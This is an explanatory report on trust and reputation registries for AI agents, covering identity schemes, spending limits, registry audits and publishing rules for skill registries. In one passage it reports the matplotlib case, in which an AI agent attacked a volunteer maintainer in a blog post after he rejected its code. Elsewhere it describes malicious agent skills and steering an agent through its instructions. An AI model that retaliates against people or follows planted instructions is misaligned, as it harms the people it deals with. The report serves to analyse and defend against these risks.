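# Trust and reputation registries for autonomous AI agents: who may publish or transact, and how authority is scoped

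## What a trust registry has to decide, and why speed matters

A trust registry for AI agents is a shared record that people and programs consult before dealing with an unfamiliar agent. An agent here is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as paying or publishing, without a person approving each one. It acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. The relying party is whoever consults the registry, such as a data seller deciding whether to serve an agent or the operator of a news feed deciding whether to carry its posts. Some registries list only identities, others add reviews or test results, and ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, combines several kinds of record.

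Businesses have long checked strangers before trading with them. A wholesaler who gets a first order from an unknown shop looks up the company, phones the owner, asks other suppliers whether the shop pays its bills, and puts the terms in a contract. AI agents deal too quickly, and often for too little money, for anyone to go through these steps.

Three open protocols recur in this field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents talk to each other and hand over tasks, and it now sits with MCP under one industry foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). x402 puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. An agent can use all three without anyone having established that it is trustworthy. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the body that writes internet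 standards, reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, in which 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif writes from a security company and recommends remedies, so has an interest in the result. The survey also predates a July release that tightened MCP's authorization rules, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, also added a safeguard by letting agents sign the "agent card" that describes what they can do, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

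### Why the usual checks come too late

Developers commonly let an agent spend by giving it an allowance. They load its wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar, and the agent spends them as it works. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the running total of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated, using data from the analytics company Chainalysis. In mid-2025 that total stood at roughly 1,500, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had passed 138 million.

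That count overstates the trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 280 days of x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. It could link only $187,861 of that to named services in the protocol's public catalogue, and at most $20.3 million could have been independent purchases. The agent economy may therefore still be very small, but it moves fast. In the Chainalysis data, the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025, and about two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour. Scripts that move an operator's own money between wallets would also lower that median, so they may account for some of the speed. A seller who wants to check such a buyer will find little history, because an hour earlier the wallet had never held any money.

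A company's staff normally sign up with a data vendor by creating an account, registering a payment method and obtaining an API key, a secret string that identifies their software to the vendor. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* lists these as the steps that payment inside a web request removes. Circle, which issues the stablecoin that most of these payments use, claims in a Linux Foundation release (2026) that the payments clear in seconds. A phone call takes minutes if someone answers, and a contract takes days.

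Cost matters as much as time. More than 87 percent of the payments Chainalysis counted were for less than ten cents. A clerk paid 30 dollars an hour costs 50 cents a minute, so one minute spent checking a ten-cent purchase costs five times as much as the purchase.

Suppose a firm's agent buys market data from other agents and posts price notices to a public feed. It may spend up to 20 dollars per purchase and 2,000 dollars a day, and post up to 100 notices an hour. At 20 dollars each, it can make 100 purchases a day, and a diligent employee could probably review them all. At ten cents each, it can make 20,000, and reviewing each for one minute would take 333 hours, a full working day for more than forty people. The feed is no easier to supervise, since the agent can post a notice every 36 seconds.

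The firm's people still decide what the agent may do, but they decide once, in advance, by setting limits that software applies each time. How well this works depends on the agent's exposure, which is the most that anyone can lose to it before someone stops it. On purchases, the firm can lose 2,000 dollars if it notices trouble the same day and 6,000 if it takes three days, provided the agent cannot change the limit. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the notices, since a false price may mislead readers who trade on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter safeguards on irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting that email. By that test, the firm should worry more about a free post than about a ten-cent purchase.

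### Four separate questions

A relying party has to settle who an agent is, who answers for it, what it is allowed to do, and how it has behaved. Writers on agent trust tend to merge or omit some of these questions. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, asks for verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorization, and accountability to a real person who can withdraw the authority. His list leaves out past conduct. Sharif's framework covers past conduct under trust but has no separate layer for accountability. These gaps matter because an agent can do well on one question and badly on another.

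**Who is this agent?** An agent usually proves its identity with a credential, a signed statement about it that a relying party can verify. The relying party may also ask for an attestation, which is signed evidence from a third party or from hardware about what the agent is or did. Such proof can help expose impostors. Humans posing as AI produced much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

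But a verified identity is not evidence of good conduct, as an attack on ordinary software shows. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) recounts that the attacker didn't steal a password, but used a misconfiguration in the project's automated release pipeline to publish the malware under TanStack's own trusted identity. The malware then stole cloud keys and login tokens from the machines of people who installed it. The signatures were valid, the pipeline had permission to publish, and anyone could identify the project responsible for the packages. devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*, a secondary account that quotes the project's own, adds that 84 versions went out before anyone on the team noticed.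 The maintainers learned of the attack from outsiders only after the release, and a security company phoned them at about the same time.

**Who answers for the agent?** In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The account's name, profile and website distinguished it from other accounts but didn't identify the person behind it. In a follow-up reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh used the agent's activity log to show that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent had acted autonomously, but he couldn't tell whether its operator had ordered the attack.

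The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. An operator can evidently admit responsibility and still leave the injured party with nobody to bill or sue. One remedy that does not require a name is a deposit, called a stake in blockchain systems, which the agent's operator forfeits if misconduct is proven.

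**What is it allowed to do?** The scope of a permission is the set of actions, resources and limits it covers. The matplotlib agent complained that the reviewer had rejected its request because he did not welcome AI contributors, and that nothing was wrong with the code. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* confirms that the refusal followed a policy requiring human contributors. Even if the code was good, the agent was not entitled to contribute it. But it needed no permission to publish on its own website, where it attacked a volunteer.

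Delegation means passing some of one's authority to an agent, and agents can also delegate to each other. Tomašev and colleagues stress that responsibility and accountability must pass along with the task. Attenuation means that the authority passed on may be narrower than the original but never wider. For example, the firm's data-buying agent could hire a helper with a limit of 5 dollars a purchase, but not 50. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires.

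**How has it behaved?** An agent's track record is the recorded outcomes of its past dealings. A reputation score is a number that someone computes from a track record, reviews or tests to predict conduct. A long record of completed payments can be weak evidence that a trader is real and reliable. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments and found that 21 percent were fictitious, meaning that the payer and payee were the same wallet or that the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Transaction fees for all the payments came to about 355,583 dollars, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, and the services that relay the payments paid those fees.

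Ling and colleagues do not claim that every linked cluster is fraudulent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers leaves similar traces. Either way, a relying party cannot tell from an identity's long record who controls it. This lets one party run many identities that look independent, known as Sybil identities, or abandon an identity with a bad record and start again under a new one, known as whitewashing.

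### One purchase and one post

Suppose the firm's agent needs a copper price and finds another agent that sells one. It checks a registry for the seller's credential, who is responsible for the seller, and how earlier buyers fared. If the results are satisfactory, it sends the seller an ordinary web request. The seller replies with a "Payment Required" code, the price (here, 12 dollars), the token and the payment network, as Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes.

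Before any money moves, the firm's payment software compares this demand with the agent's scope. The agent may buy market data, and 12 dollars is under the 20-dollar limit for a single purchase. The software also checks the daily total. If the agent has already spent 1,990 dollars today, the purchase would bring the total to 2,002, which is over the daily limit, so the software refuses it. If the purchase stays within the daily limit, the wallet signs an authorization for the payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.

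The seller now decides whether to go ahead with the sale. It checks that the signature is valid and, if it restricts who it sells to, that the agent's credential hasn't been revoked. A service called a facilitator settles the transfer by relaying the signed payment to the blockchain, and the seller returns the data. Either side can then report how the deal went, which adds to the other's track record.

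The seller receives the money before it sends the data, so it needs to know very little about the buyer. The buyer risks receiving a stale or invented price, so it has far more use for a registry, especially the part that records conduct.

The agent then drafts a notice that copper has risen two percent and submits it to the public feed. Here the feed's operator is the relying party. Its software verifies the agent's credential, identifies the firm responsible for it, confirms that the agent's scope includes posting to this feed, and counts the agent's notices from the past hour. If the agent has already posted 100, the new notice has to wait. The operator may also check how often the agent's earlier notices needed correcting, and limit a new agent to a few posts until it has a track record. Depending on the results, the feed publishes the notice, holds it for a person to read, or rejects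 it.

A notice can pass all these checks and still be wrong if the seller's price was wrong. The firm would lose 12 dollars, but readers who traded on the notice could lose much more, and a correction an hour later would not reverse their trades. The firm's daily budget limits the agent's purchases but not its notices, which are free to post, so only the hourly limit restricts how many false ones it can post.

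## Registering an agent and tying it to someone accountable

Registering an agent gives it a name that others can look up and a cryptographic key to prove that the name is its own. The designs differ in who may claim a name, who checks the claim, and how far the name can be traced to a person or company accountable for the agent. The firm whose agent buys market data and posts price notices could register the agent on a blockchain or under the firm's own web domain. It could also skip registration and publish a key for websites to check.

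### A token on a blockchain

ERC-8004's Identity Registry is a program that has run on Ethereum since January 2026. To register an agent, the firm first writes a short, structured registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. The firm can put this file on a website, on IPFS (a file-sharing network) or directly on the blockchain. It then sends the file's location to the Registry, which creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to the firm's blockchain account. The number and the chain together identify the agent worldwide, for example as "agent 4,205 on Base" (Singh, *What is ERC-8004?*, 2026). The token is an NFT, the kind of token used for digital collectibles, so the firm can sell it.

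Each agent has an owner address, which holds the token representing its identity, and an agent wallet, which receives payments and handles daily transactions. QuickNode, a company that sells access to blockchains, warns that developers often confuse the two. They are the same address at first, but the owner can switch to a separate wallet by supplying a signature that proves control of it. If the two are separate, a thief who steals the agent wallet's key can take the wallet's money but not the agent's identity.

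A relying party follows this chain in reverse, from the number to the file to the agent's web address. It learns that whoever holds a particular key chose that file. According to the standard, published on Ethereum's site, cryptography cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The Registry doesn't check who controls the web addresses in the file either. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave every agent a web domain but left users to check that the domain and agent belonged together. Checking inside the Registry would have required an oracle network, a group of outside services that report facts to a blockchain. A later draft dropped the compulsory domain. Anyone can therefore register an agent under the firm's name, with the firm's logo and their own wallet.

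Anyone with a blockchain account can register an agent. Registrants pay the blockchain's transaction fee, called gas, which is highest on Ethereum and far lower on chains such as Base, according to QuickNode. No company approves the entries, but someone may still be able to change the rules. Mantlescan, a public viewer for the Mantle blockchain, shows that the Registry there is a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that passes every call to a second contract containing the rules. According to the notes in a copy of the code, *UPGRADEABLE IMPLEMENTATION*, only the owner can replace that second contract. If the official deployment works the same way, whoever holds the owner's key can change the rules for every registered agent.

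### A name under a web domain

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on the domain-name system (DNS), which translates names like example.com into network addresses. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, developed ANS, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it would launch ANS as an open standard. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Backs Open DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* names Cisco, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Infoblox as backers. The published specifications are still drafts.

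The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), sets out the registration procedure. The firm sends the agent's details and public key to a registration authority, which checks them against its policies, by software or by hand. If the details pass, a certificate authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the name. The registration authority stores the certificate with the agent's details and confirms the registration. Certificates expire, so the firm has to repeat part of the procedure periodically.

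The current version requires the firm to prove that it controls its domain. Feedbagel's *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service (ANS)*, a secondary summary, reports that the firm does this through ACME, the automated procedure ordinary websites use to get certificates. The authority then issues a pair of certificates and records every change in the agent's status in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The log lets the firm check the authority's conduct. If the authority issued a certificate for the firm's agent to an impostor and logged it, the firm could find the entry and object. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a closely related academic design that also publishes DNS records, so that outsiders can compare the agent's version, key and current status across several places.

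In *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an example agent the name ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which includes a version number. A relying party confirms that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the other party holds the key. These checks take time. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) points out that ANS spreads an agent's details over several DNS records and other files, which each inquirer has to collect and combine. A buyer can keep the results for a seller it deals with all day, but a buyer that meets a new seller every few seconds has to repeat the work each time.

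Anyone who controls a domain can register an agent, and most domains carry a yearly fee. An impostor can't get an agent name under a firm's domain without taking over the domain or fooling the authority. But he can buy a lookalike domain, and ANS would correctly verify that his agent belongs to that domain.

### A signature on every request

Web Bot Auth, a scheme that Cloudflare engineers helped draft, needs no central register. A firm that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website. When the agent visits another site, the agent signs part of the request, including that site's name and an expiry time, and indicates where to find the public key. The site fetches that key, or uses a copy it has kept, and checks the signature. An eavesdropper who copies the request can't use it on a different site or after it expires.

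The site learns that the request came from someone with the firm's key. Before signatures, it had to rely on the name a visiting program gave itself, which anyone can copy, or on network addresses, which change and which many customers of a cloud company share. The firm pays for little beyond its website and needs nobody's approval to publish a key. Each site chooses which keys to admit, so large sites and the companies that filter traffic for them have much of the power that a registry's operator would have elsewhere.

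The same method works with blockchain identities. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes ERC-8128, a standard for signing each web request with an Ethereum key. A site could check the signature and look up the key in ERC-8004 to find which agent it belongs to.

### What 173,473 registrations amount to

Only the blockchain design has a public record large enough for outsiders to audit. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026 and tried to fetch the file for each one.

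| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file location given | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The percentages in the fourth row work out to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7 percent of the total. This is a generous count of working agents. The abstract describes these services as live, but the classification only required the file to declare one, and the declared address may not work. The count also leaves out some agents that declare services, because Xiong and colleagues rejected any file whose type label did not exactly match the standard's. Including services in the rejected files raises the shares only slightly, to 3.5, 5.2 and 15.9 percent.

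An entry that is still empty after a week will probably stay empty. Registering first and adding a file later is legitimate, but of the owners on Ethereum and BSC who did so, more than nine in ten added the file within a day. Most of the empty entries were therefore probably not agents under construction, though some might have been.

BSC appears healthier, since five in six of its agents have a valid file, but most of these files are copies. Two templates account for 85 percent of the BSC agents that have a usable description. Across all three chains, 98,702 agents share 14,530 distinct descriptions. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 0.9 percent of agents had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had done anything with the registration after setting it up. These criteria would exclude a reliable agent that never needs an update, so they are too strict for estimating how many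 agents work.

On Ethereum, bulk registration explains much of the concentrated ownership. 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the chain's total, and the largest transaction created 182. Some of the big holders are platforms that register agents on behalf of others. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to separate addresses. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract, each linked to a different service. The registered owner may therefore be an intermediary that has never run the agent.

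BSC's even spread of ownership is weak evidence of many independent operators, because the registry's owners can only be counted by wallet and one person can open a new wallet for every agent. The repeated templates suggest that some people did something like this.

These numbers have since grown a great deal. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 chains on 3 August. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite a public counter showing more than 550,000 by October, over three times the May figure. Some of the increase comes from including more chains, and the counts are inconsistent. Jin and colleagues report 40,591 identities on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues found there almost three months earlier. The gap may exist because Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public registry interface, whereas Xiong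 and colleagues read the registrations off the blockchain.

Most of the growth came from BSC, the chain where templates were most common, which went from 90,145 identities to 238,206 between the two studies. Nobody has repeated the full file check on the larger population, but Jin and colleagues did a partial one. They found that 20,922 identities, or 5.4 percent, list an MCP service, which other agents could use as a tool. They traced a sample of these to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction in 2026, so many of the entries that list such a service have active accounts behind them. The other 94.6 percent of identities may offer other kinds of services, or none.

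A high registration count mainly shows that registering is cheap, and a relying party learns almost nothing from knowing that an agent is registered. At present, each buyer has to devise its own test for whether an agent is live, or do without one. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test and that search tools hide agents that fail it.

### What stays hidden behind the name

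Suppose the seller of copper prices passes every identity check on Monday. On Tuesday its operator switches to a cheaper AI model, rewrites the instructions and connects a different data source. The seller still passes, because its name, key and web address haven't changed. A developer raised this problem in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, objecting that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the underlying model in what an agent signs, although agents can behave very differently on different models.

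Whether a change to an agent's registration file leaves a trace depends on where the file is stored. On IPFS, a file's location is computed from its contents, so a changed file needs a new location, and the blockchain records the update. A file on an ordinary website can change without anyone noticing, and 27 percent of the agents on Base keep theirs on one. Even a permanent file only describes the agent and gives the address where it can be reached, and the operator can replace everything at that address without changing the file.

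ANS puts a version number in the name, which helps if the operator is honest about versions. Supporters make broader claims. CIO Dive reported from the launch announcement that ANS will let users verify an agent's permissions and whether its code has changed. Sine (2026), an executive at GoDaddy, which stands to sell more domain names, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses will be able to tell whether an agent's software or ownership has changed. The project's own site describes a narrower role for ANS and leaves applications to "decide what a peer may do".

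Sine's example is a hard case for ANS. A supplier buys the agent that a company uses to choose among suppliers, keeps its software and domain name, and subtly steers it towards recommending the supplier's products. A check of the domain, certificate and key would find nothing wrong, because the new owner has acquired all three. If the supplier steers the agent by adding a line to its instructions, the software version needn't change either. Somebody would have to report the sale to the registry, and the supplier has an incentive not to. Retesting the agent could reveal the bias, but only if someone knows to retest it.

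It is also somewhat unclear what the name refers to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, discussed how loosely existing standards separate a piece of software from one running copy of it. The firm may run fifty copies of its agent under one registration, and each may start helpers of its own. If one copy posts a false price, the registration identifies the firm's software but not the copy, so the firm needs its own logs to find out which copy posted it.

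Finally, a key does not necessarily lead to anyone a court could summon. An ERC-8004 identity leads to a blockchain account, which its owner can open without giving a name. A domain leads to a registrar that has a record of the paying customer, although public records often hide the customer's name and a fraudster may have given a false one. Registration would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, only if it had named a verified operator, because a blockchain identity alone would have been another pseudonym, like the GitHub account.

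### Who should run the registry

Supporters of open blockchains argue that strangers need a record that none of them controls. Singh, whose employer Alchemy sells blockchain infrastructure, contrasts this with marketplace reviews, which are stored in one company's database. With an open record, an agent keeps its identity after a dispute with a platform, and anyone can register without permission. But a registry open to everyone also fills up with empty entries, as the audit above shows. Whether anyone controls the record also depends on who may replace the Registry's rules.

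Sine argues for using the domain-name system because companies already have domains and the internet can already look them up. He fears that proprietary schemes would otherwise split agents into closed networks, each favouring its own merchants. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* quotes the Foundation's description of ANS as federated and free of central control. That is true in that no single company keeps the whole list, but an operator still depends on several organisations, any of which can cut it off. A registrar can suspend its domain, for example, and a certificate authority can refuse it a certificate. Businesses have lived with this risk on the web for years, though a hobbyist without a domain would find a blockchain account easier to get.

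Neither approach establishes which legal person is responsible for an agent. Commercial "know your agent" checks, modeled on the checks banks must make on their customers' identities, are meant to fill that gap. A company examines an operator's documents once and then vouches for the operator's agents, so that sellers don't have to repeat the work. But if operators pay for their own approval, a checking company that rejects many of them loses business to a more lenient one. A relying party therefore has to assess the checking company as well as the agent.

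Outside providers can also check agents listed in an open registry. Under *ERC-8126*, a draft Ethereum standard, a verification provider looks up an agent's ERC-8004 number, fetches the registration file and uses the details in it, such as the wallet and web addresses, for its checks. Anyone could still register, but a cautious buyer could deal only with agents checked by a provider it trusts.

States have the best information about legal persons, because they keep the company registers and issue identity documents. They can also compel an operator to appear in court, which no blockchain or registrar can do. But an agent may deal with sellers in a dozen countries in an hour, and those countries would have to recognise one another's registers. A state could also silence an operator it dislikes by refusing to register its agents.

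Which of these a relying party needs depends on what it could lose. A valid payment can be enough for the data seller, but the public feed's operator has good reason to require a company it can hold accountable. A single identity scheme for both would be either too strict for the buyer or too lax for the publisher.

### The case against naming everyone

The simplest rule would tie every agent to a named person, which is close to what Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance asks for. Flanagan, a digital-identity consultant who followed several sessions on agent identity at the San Francisco meeting, accepts the main reason for such a rule. If an agent overspends or leaks a secret, somebody has to work out who bears the loss, and knowing who was involved and what authority they had helps.

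Flanagan's objection concerns the cases where nothing goes wrong. People will use agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness or find a new job without their employer's knowledge. Web tracking already reveals a good deal about a person, but an agent's requests may also reveal what the person wants and under what constraints. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a secret job interview. A list of the airline sites the traveller visited would reveal none of these details. If the agent carries the same identifier everywhere, the companies it deals with can combine their records and work out all of them.

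One reply, which Flanagan makes herself, is that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She notes that knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether it should succeed, and that proof of permission need not include a name. A housing site needs to know that the agent may request a viewing, and perhaps that it isn't one of a thousand copies trying to book every slot. It can learn the tenant's name when the tenant applies. Flanagan still worries that the details services exchange to trust an agent may identify its user anyway.

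An agent could prevent most of this by using a different identifier with each service. But then no service could see how it behaved elsewhere, and a dishonest operator could pose as many customers at once. Reputation depends on linking an agent's dealings, which is what the privacy objection is about. This conflict is hard to resolve technically, because a seller that can use the link to recognise a cheat can also use it to recognise a patient.

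As a compromise, an intermediary could hold the operator's name and reveal it only when someone shows evidence of harm. Domain registrars that hide their customers' details from the public already do something similar. But the intermediary's list of who runs which agent would be attractive to thieves and governments, and the intermediary would have to judge which complaints are serious.

Public blockchains make the problem worse, since anyone can read the payments. Once a seller links an agent's wallet to a customer, it can look up everything else the wallet has bought, including earlier purchases. This affects companies too, since a rival that recognised the wallet of a trading firm's agent could watch which metals the agent asked about and guess what the firm was about to trade.

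The firm still has a weak claim to anonymity when it publishes price notices, because strangers act on them. A person searching for a flat has a much stronger claim, because the search puts others at hardly any risk of loss. A registry could therefore require a verified legal name from operators whose agents publish to the public or hold other people's money, and accept a pseudonym from those whose agents only make small purchases and pay in advance.

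## Deciding who may publish, and who may remove what is published

A spending limit does not protect strangers who read an agent's posts or install its software, so permission to publish should be separate from permission to buy. A site that hosts posts or software also needs its own rule about which agents to admit, whatever limits their principals have set.

Some publications are easier to take back than others. When an editor reverses an agent's bad edit to an online encyclopedia, everyone who reads the page afterwards sees the correction. A false registry listing can send other agents to an impostor until someone removes it. Deleting the original copy of a software package does not affect the copies already running on people's computers.

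Skills are even harder to recall. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent follows to do a task such as summarising videos. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that an installed skill can use all of the agent's capabilities, not only those listed in the skill's description. The paper describes a malicious campaign, first reported by Zenity Labs, in which the hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of a warning. Copies survived in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listings, and on the machines of people who had already installed them. Because a skill is just a set of files, the framework has no way to recall every copy.

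### Open posting

The simplest rule is to let anyone publish and deal with complaints afterwards. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, started with nearly this rule. In February 2026 it required only a GitHub account at least one week old (The Hacker News, 2026). A user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives the minimum as fourteen days, so the requirement may have changed. An age limit stops an attacker from using an account the day it is opened, but not from opening a hundred accounts and waiting.

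Open posting helped ClawHub grow quickly, but it also let in a good deal of malware. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. For *ClawHavoc* (2026), Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February the registry had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Koi sells protection against such skills, but it named each of the original 341, so others could check its work.

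Other counts are far lower or far higher. *Technical Report* (2026), a security study of the same registry, confirmed 76 highly malicious skills by hand. That count leaves out flagged skills the team had no time to review, and it counts a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or author. Xiong and Zhang looked at 61,990 listings that three automated scanners had all examined. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, and all three flagged only 446. Most flags meant "suspicious". The scanner built on a language model gave that label to 22,862 listings and labeled one malicious. Readers need to know who judged the skills, and by what test, to interpret any count of bad skills on ClawHub.

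Open posting also relies on users to notice problems, but Xiong and Zhang found that 78 percent of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the readable skills, 85 percent contained text suggesting that they used sensitive powers, such as running commands or connecting to the internet. That figure is a loose measure, since a web address in the text was enough to count as evidence of internet access, but it suggests that few skills are harmless by design.

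### Proving a name or a build process

The official MCP Registry lists servers, which are programs that supply agents with tools or data. Anyone may publish there, but only under a name they control. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three ways to prove control. A developer with the GitHub account alice can log in through GitHub and use names that begin with io.github.alice. A company can use names based on its web domain by signing its login and publishing the matching public key either in the domain's DNS records or on its website.

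The Registry used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name. It now lets only owners do so, which prevents ordinary members from overwriting the organisation's servers. However, the Registry can't determine from GitHub's interactive login who owns an organisation, so at present nobody can publish under an organisation's name that way. Owners have to use an automated build or a specially configured access token instead.

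This rule stops Alice from publishing as example.com, but she can still publish malware as Alice. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the Registry checks names and leaves code scanning to others, including the package indexes that store the code and the directories that copy the Registry's entries. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* describes one such directory. To be included, developers first publish to the open Registry and then email GitHub to request a listing.

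Proof of a name also fails if someone steals the password or token a project uses to publish. Trusted publishing is meant to remove the need for a permanent token. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, offers it, and OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes ClawHub's version for packages. The maintainers publish the first release in the ordinary way, then tell ClawHub which code repository and which automated workflow in it may publish later releases. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. If both match the names on file, ClawHub accepts the release without a stored token.

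ClawHub's version still requires the permanent token for releases that start automatically when a developer tags a new version, so projects that publish this way have to keep a token that could be stolen. A more basic limit is that the check establishes which process published a release, but not who controlled that process. It could not have caught the attacker who released malware through TanStack's own pipeline, because that pipeline was the authorised publisher.

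### Trials and vouching

A registry can also judge publishers by a sample of their work. Wikipedia does this with editing bots. A bot's operator asks for approval, and the bot makes a limited number of edits while people watch. Once approved, it keeps to a modest speed. The operator of the price feed could likewise have a person read the first 50 notices from the firm's agent before allowing it 100 an hour.

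A trial of this length would catch an agent that is often wrong but would probably miss one that is wrong occasionally. If one notice in a hundred is false, the chance that all 50 trial notices are correct is about 60 percent (0.99^50). Once approved, the agent would post a false notice every hour on average. The feed's staff would have to read about 300 notices to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

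A dishonest publisher can also behave well until the trial ends. Li and colleagues cite skills, documented by the security company Snyk, that were harmless at first but designed to receive malicious content once enough people had installed them. Users had approved each skill by name, so their approval carried over to whatever its author later published under that name. A registry could approve each version separately, but this would delay every honest update, including urgent repairs. Anthropic reviews submissions to its software directories both before and after admitting them, which at least gives it a chance to notice a change.

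Under a vouching rule, a newcomer can publish only after an existing member vouches for them. Vouch, a tool the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in 2026, applies this rule to open-source projects. Vouching is probably the best of these rules against mass uploads, because a stranger gains nothing by opening more accounts. Matplotlib turned an agent away under a policy requiring human contributors. Vouching would also let a project like this admit agents whose operators a maintainer knows.

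One careless endorsement can let in many bad publishers. If every new member may vouch for three others, an attacker who gets one account admitted can add 3 more, then 9, then 27, for a total of 39 in three rounds. A project can prevent this by letting only long-standing members vouch, and by suspending everyone a cheat has brought in. Helping a capable newcomer who knows nobody is harder. A small project may accept losing such people, but a registry that depends on tens of thousands of strangers could hardly operate this way.

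### How much checking deters a cheat

Each of these rules lets in some bad publishers, so a registry also has to check what they publish. Take an agent that submits 5,000 items a day to a site whose reviewers can check 200. If they choose at random, they have a 4 percent chance of looking at any given bad item. The publisher expects to pay 4 percent of the penalty for each bad item, so the penalty deters only if it is more than 25 times the gain. If a bad item earns 10 dollars, the penalty has to exceed 250. (If the reviewers work before publication, a cheat they catch also loses the gain, and the multiple falls to 24.)

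That assumes reviewers recognise every bad item they see. If they recognise only half, the required penalty doubles to 50 times the gain. The required penalty also rises as a registry grows. A team that could reread 4 percent of ClawHub's listings in March could have reread only 2 percent in June, so the penalty would have had to be about 49 times the gain. But if a registry can only ban accounts, the penalty is roughly the trouble of opening another account and waiting a week or two, so occasional checks hardly deter publishers who can do that.

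Random checks are more likely to catch someone who uploads in bulk. If reviewers check 4 percent of listings, a publisher with 50 bad items has only a 13 percent chance that none of them is checked. If the registry responds to one bad item by removing everything from the same source, even light checking makes a large campaign risky for the attacker. At that rate, reviewers would have checked, on average, about 13 of the 335 skills in the campaign that Koi found. They would still have had to recognise those skills as malicious and connect them to the copies that the attacker published under other accounts.

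Software can check every item, but it makes many mistakes. Xiong and Zhang asked two security specialists to judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output. They then settled the specialists' disagreements and weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
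| Static analysis (fixed rules applied to the files) | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal (many antivirus engines combined) | 25% | 15% |

A "problem" here is anything that deserves a person's attention, not just malware. The rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the pool was small and contained only skills whose latest version matched an archive from March.

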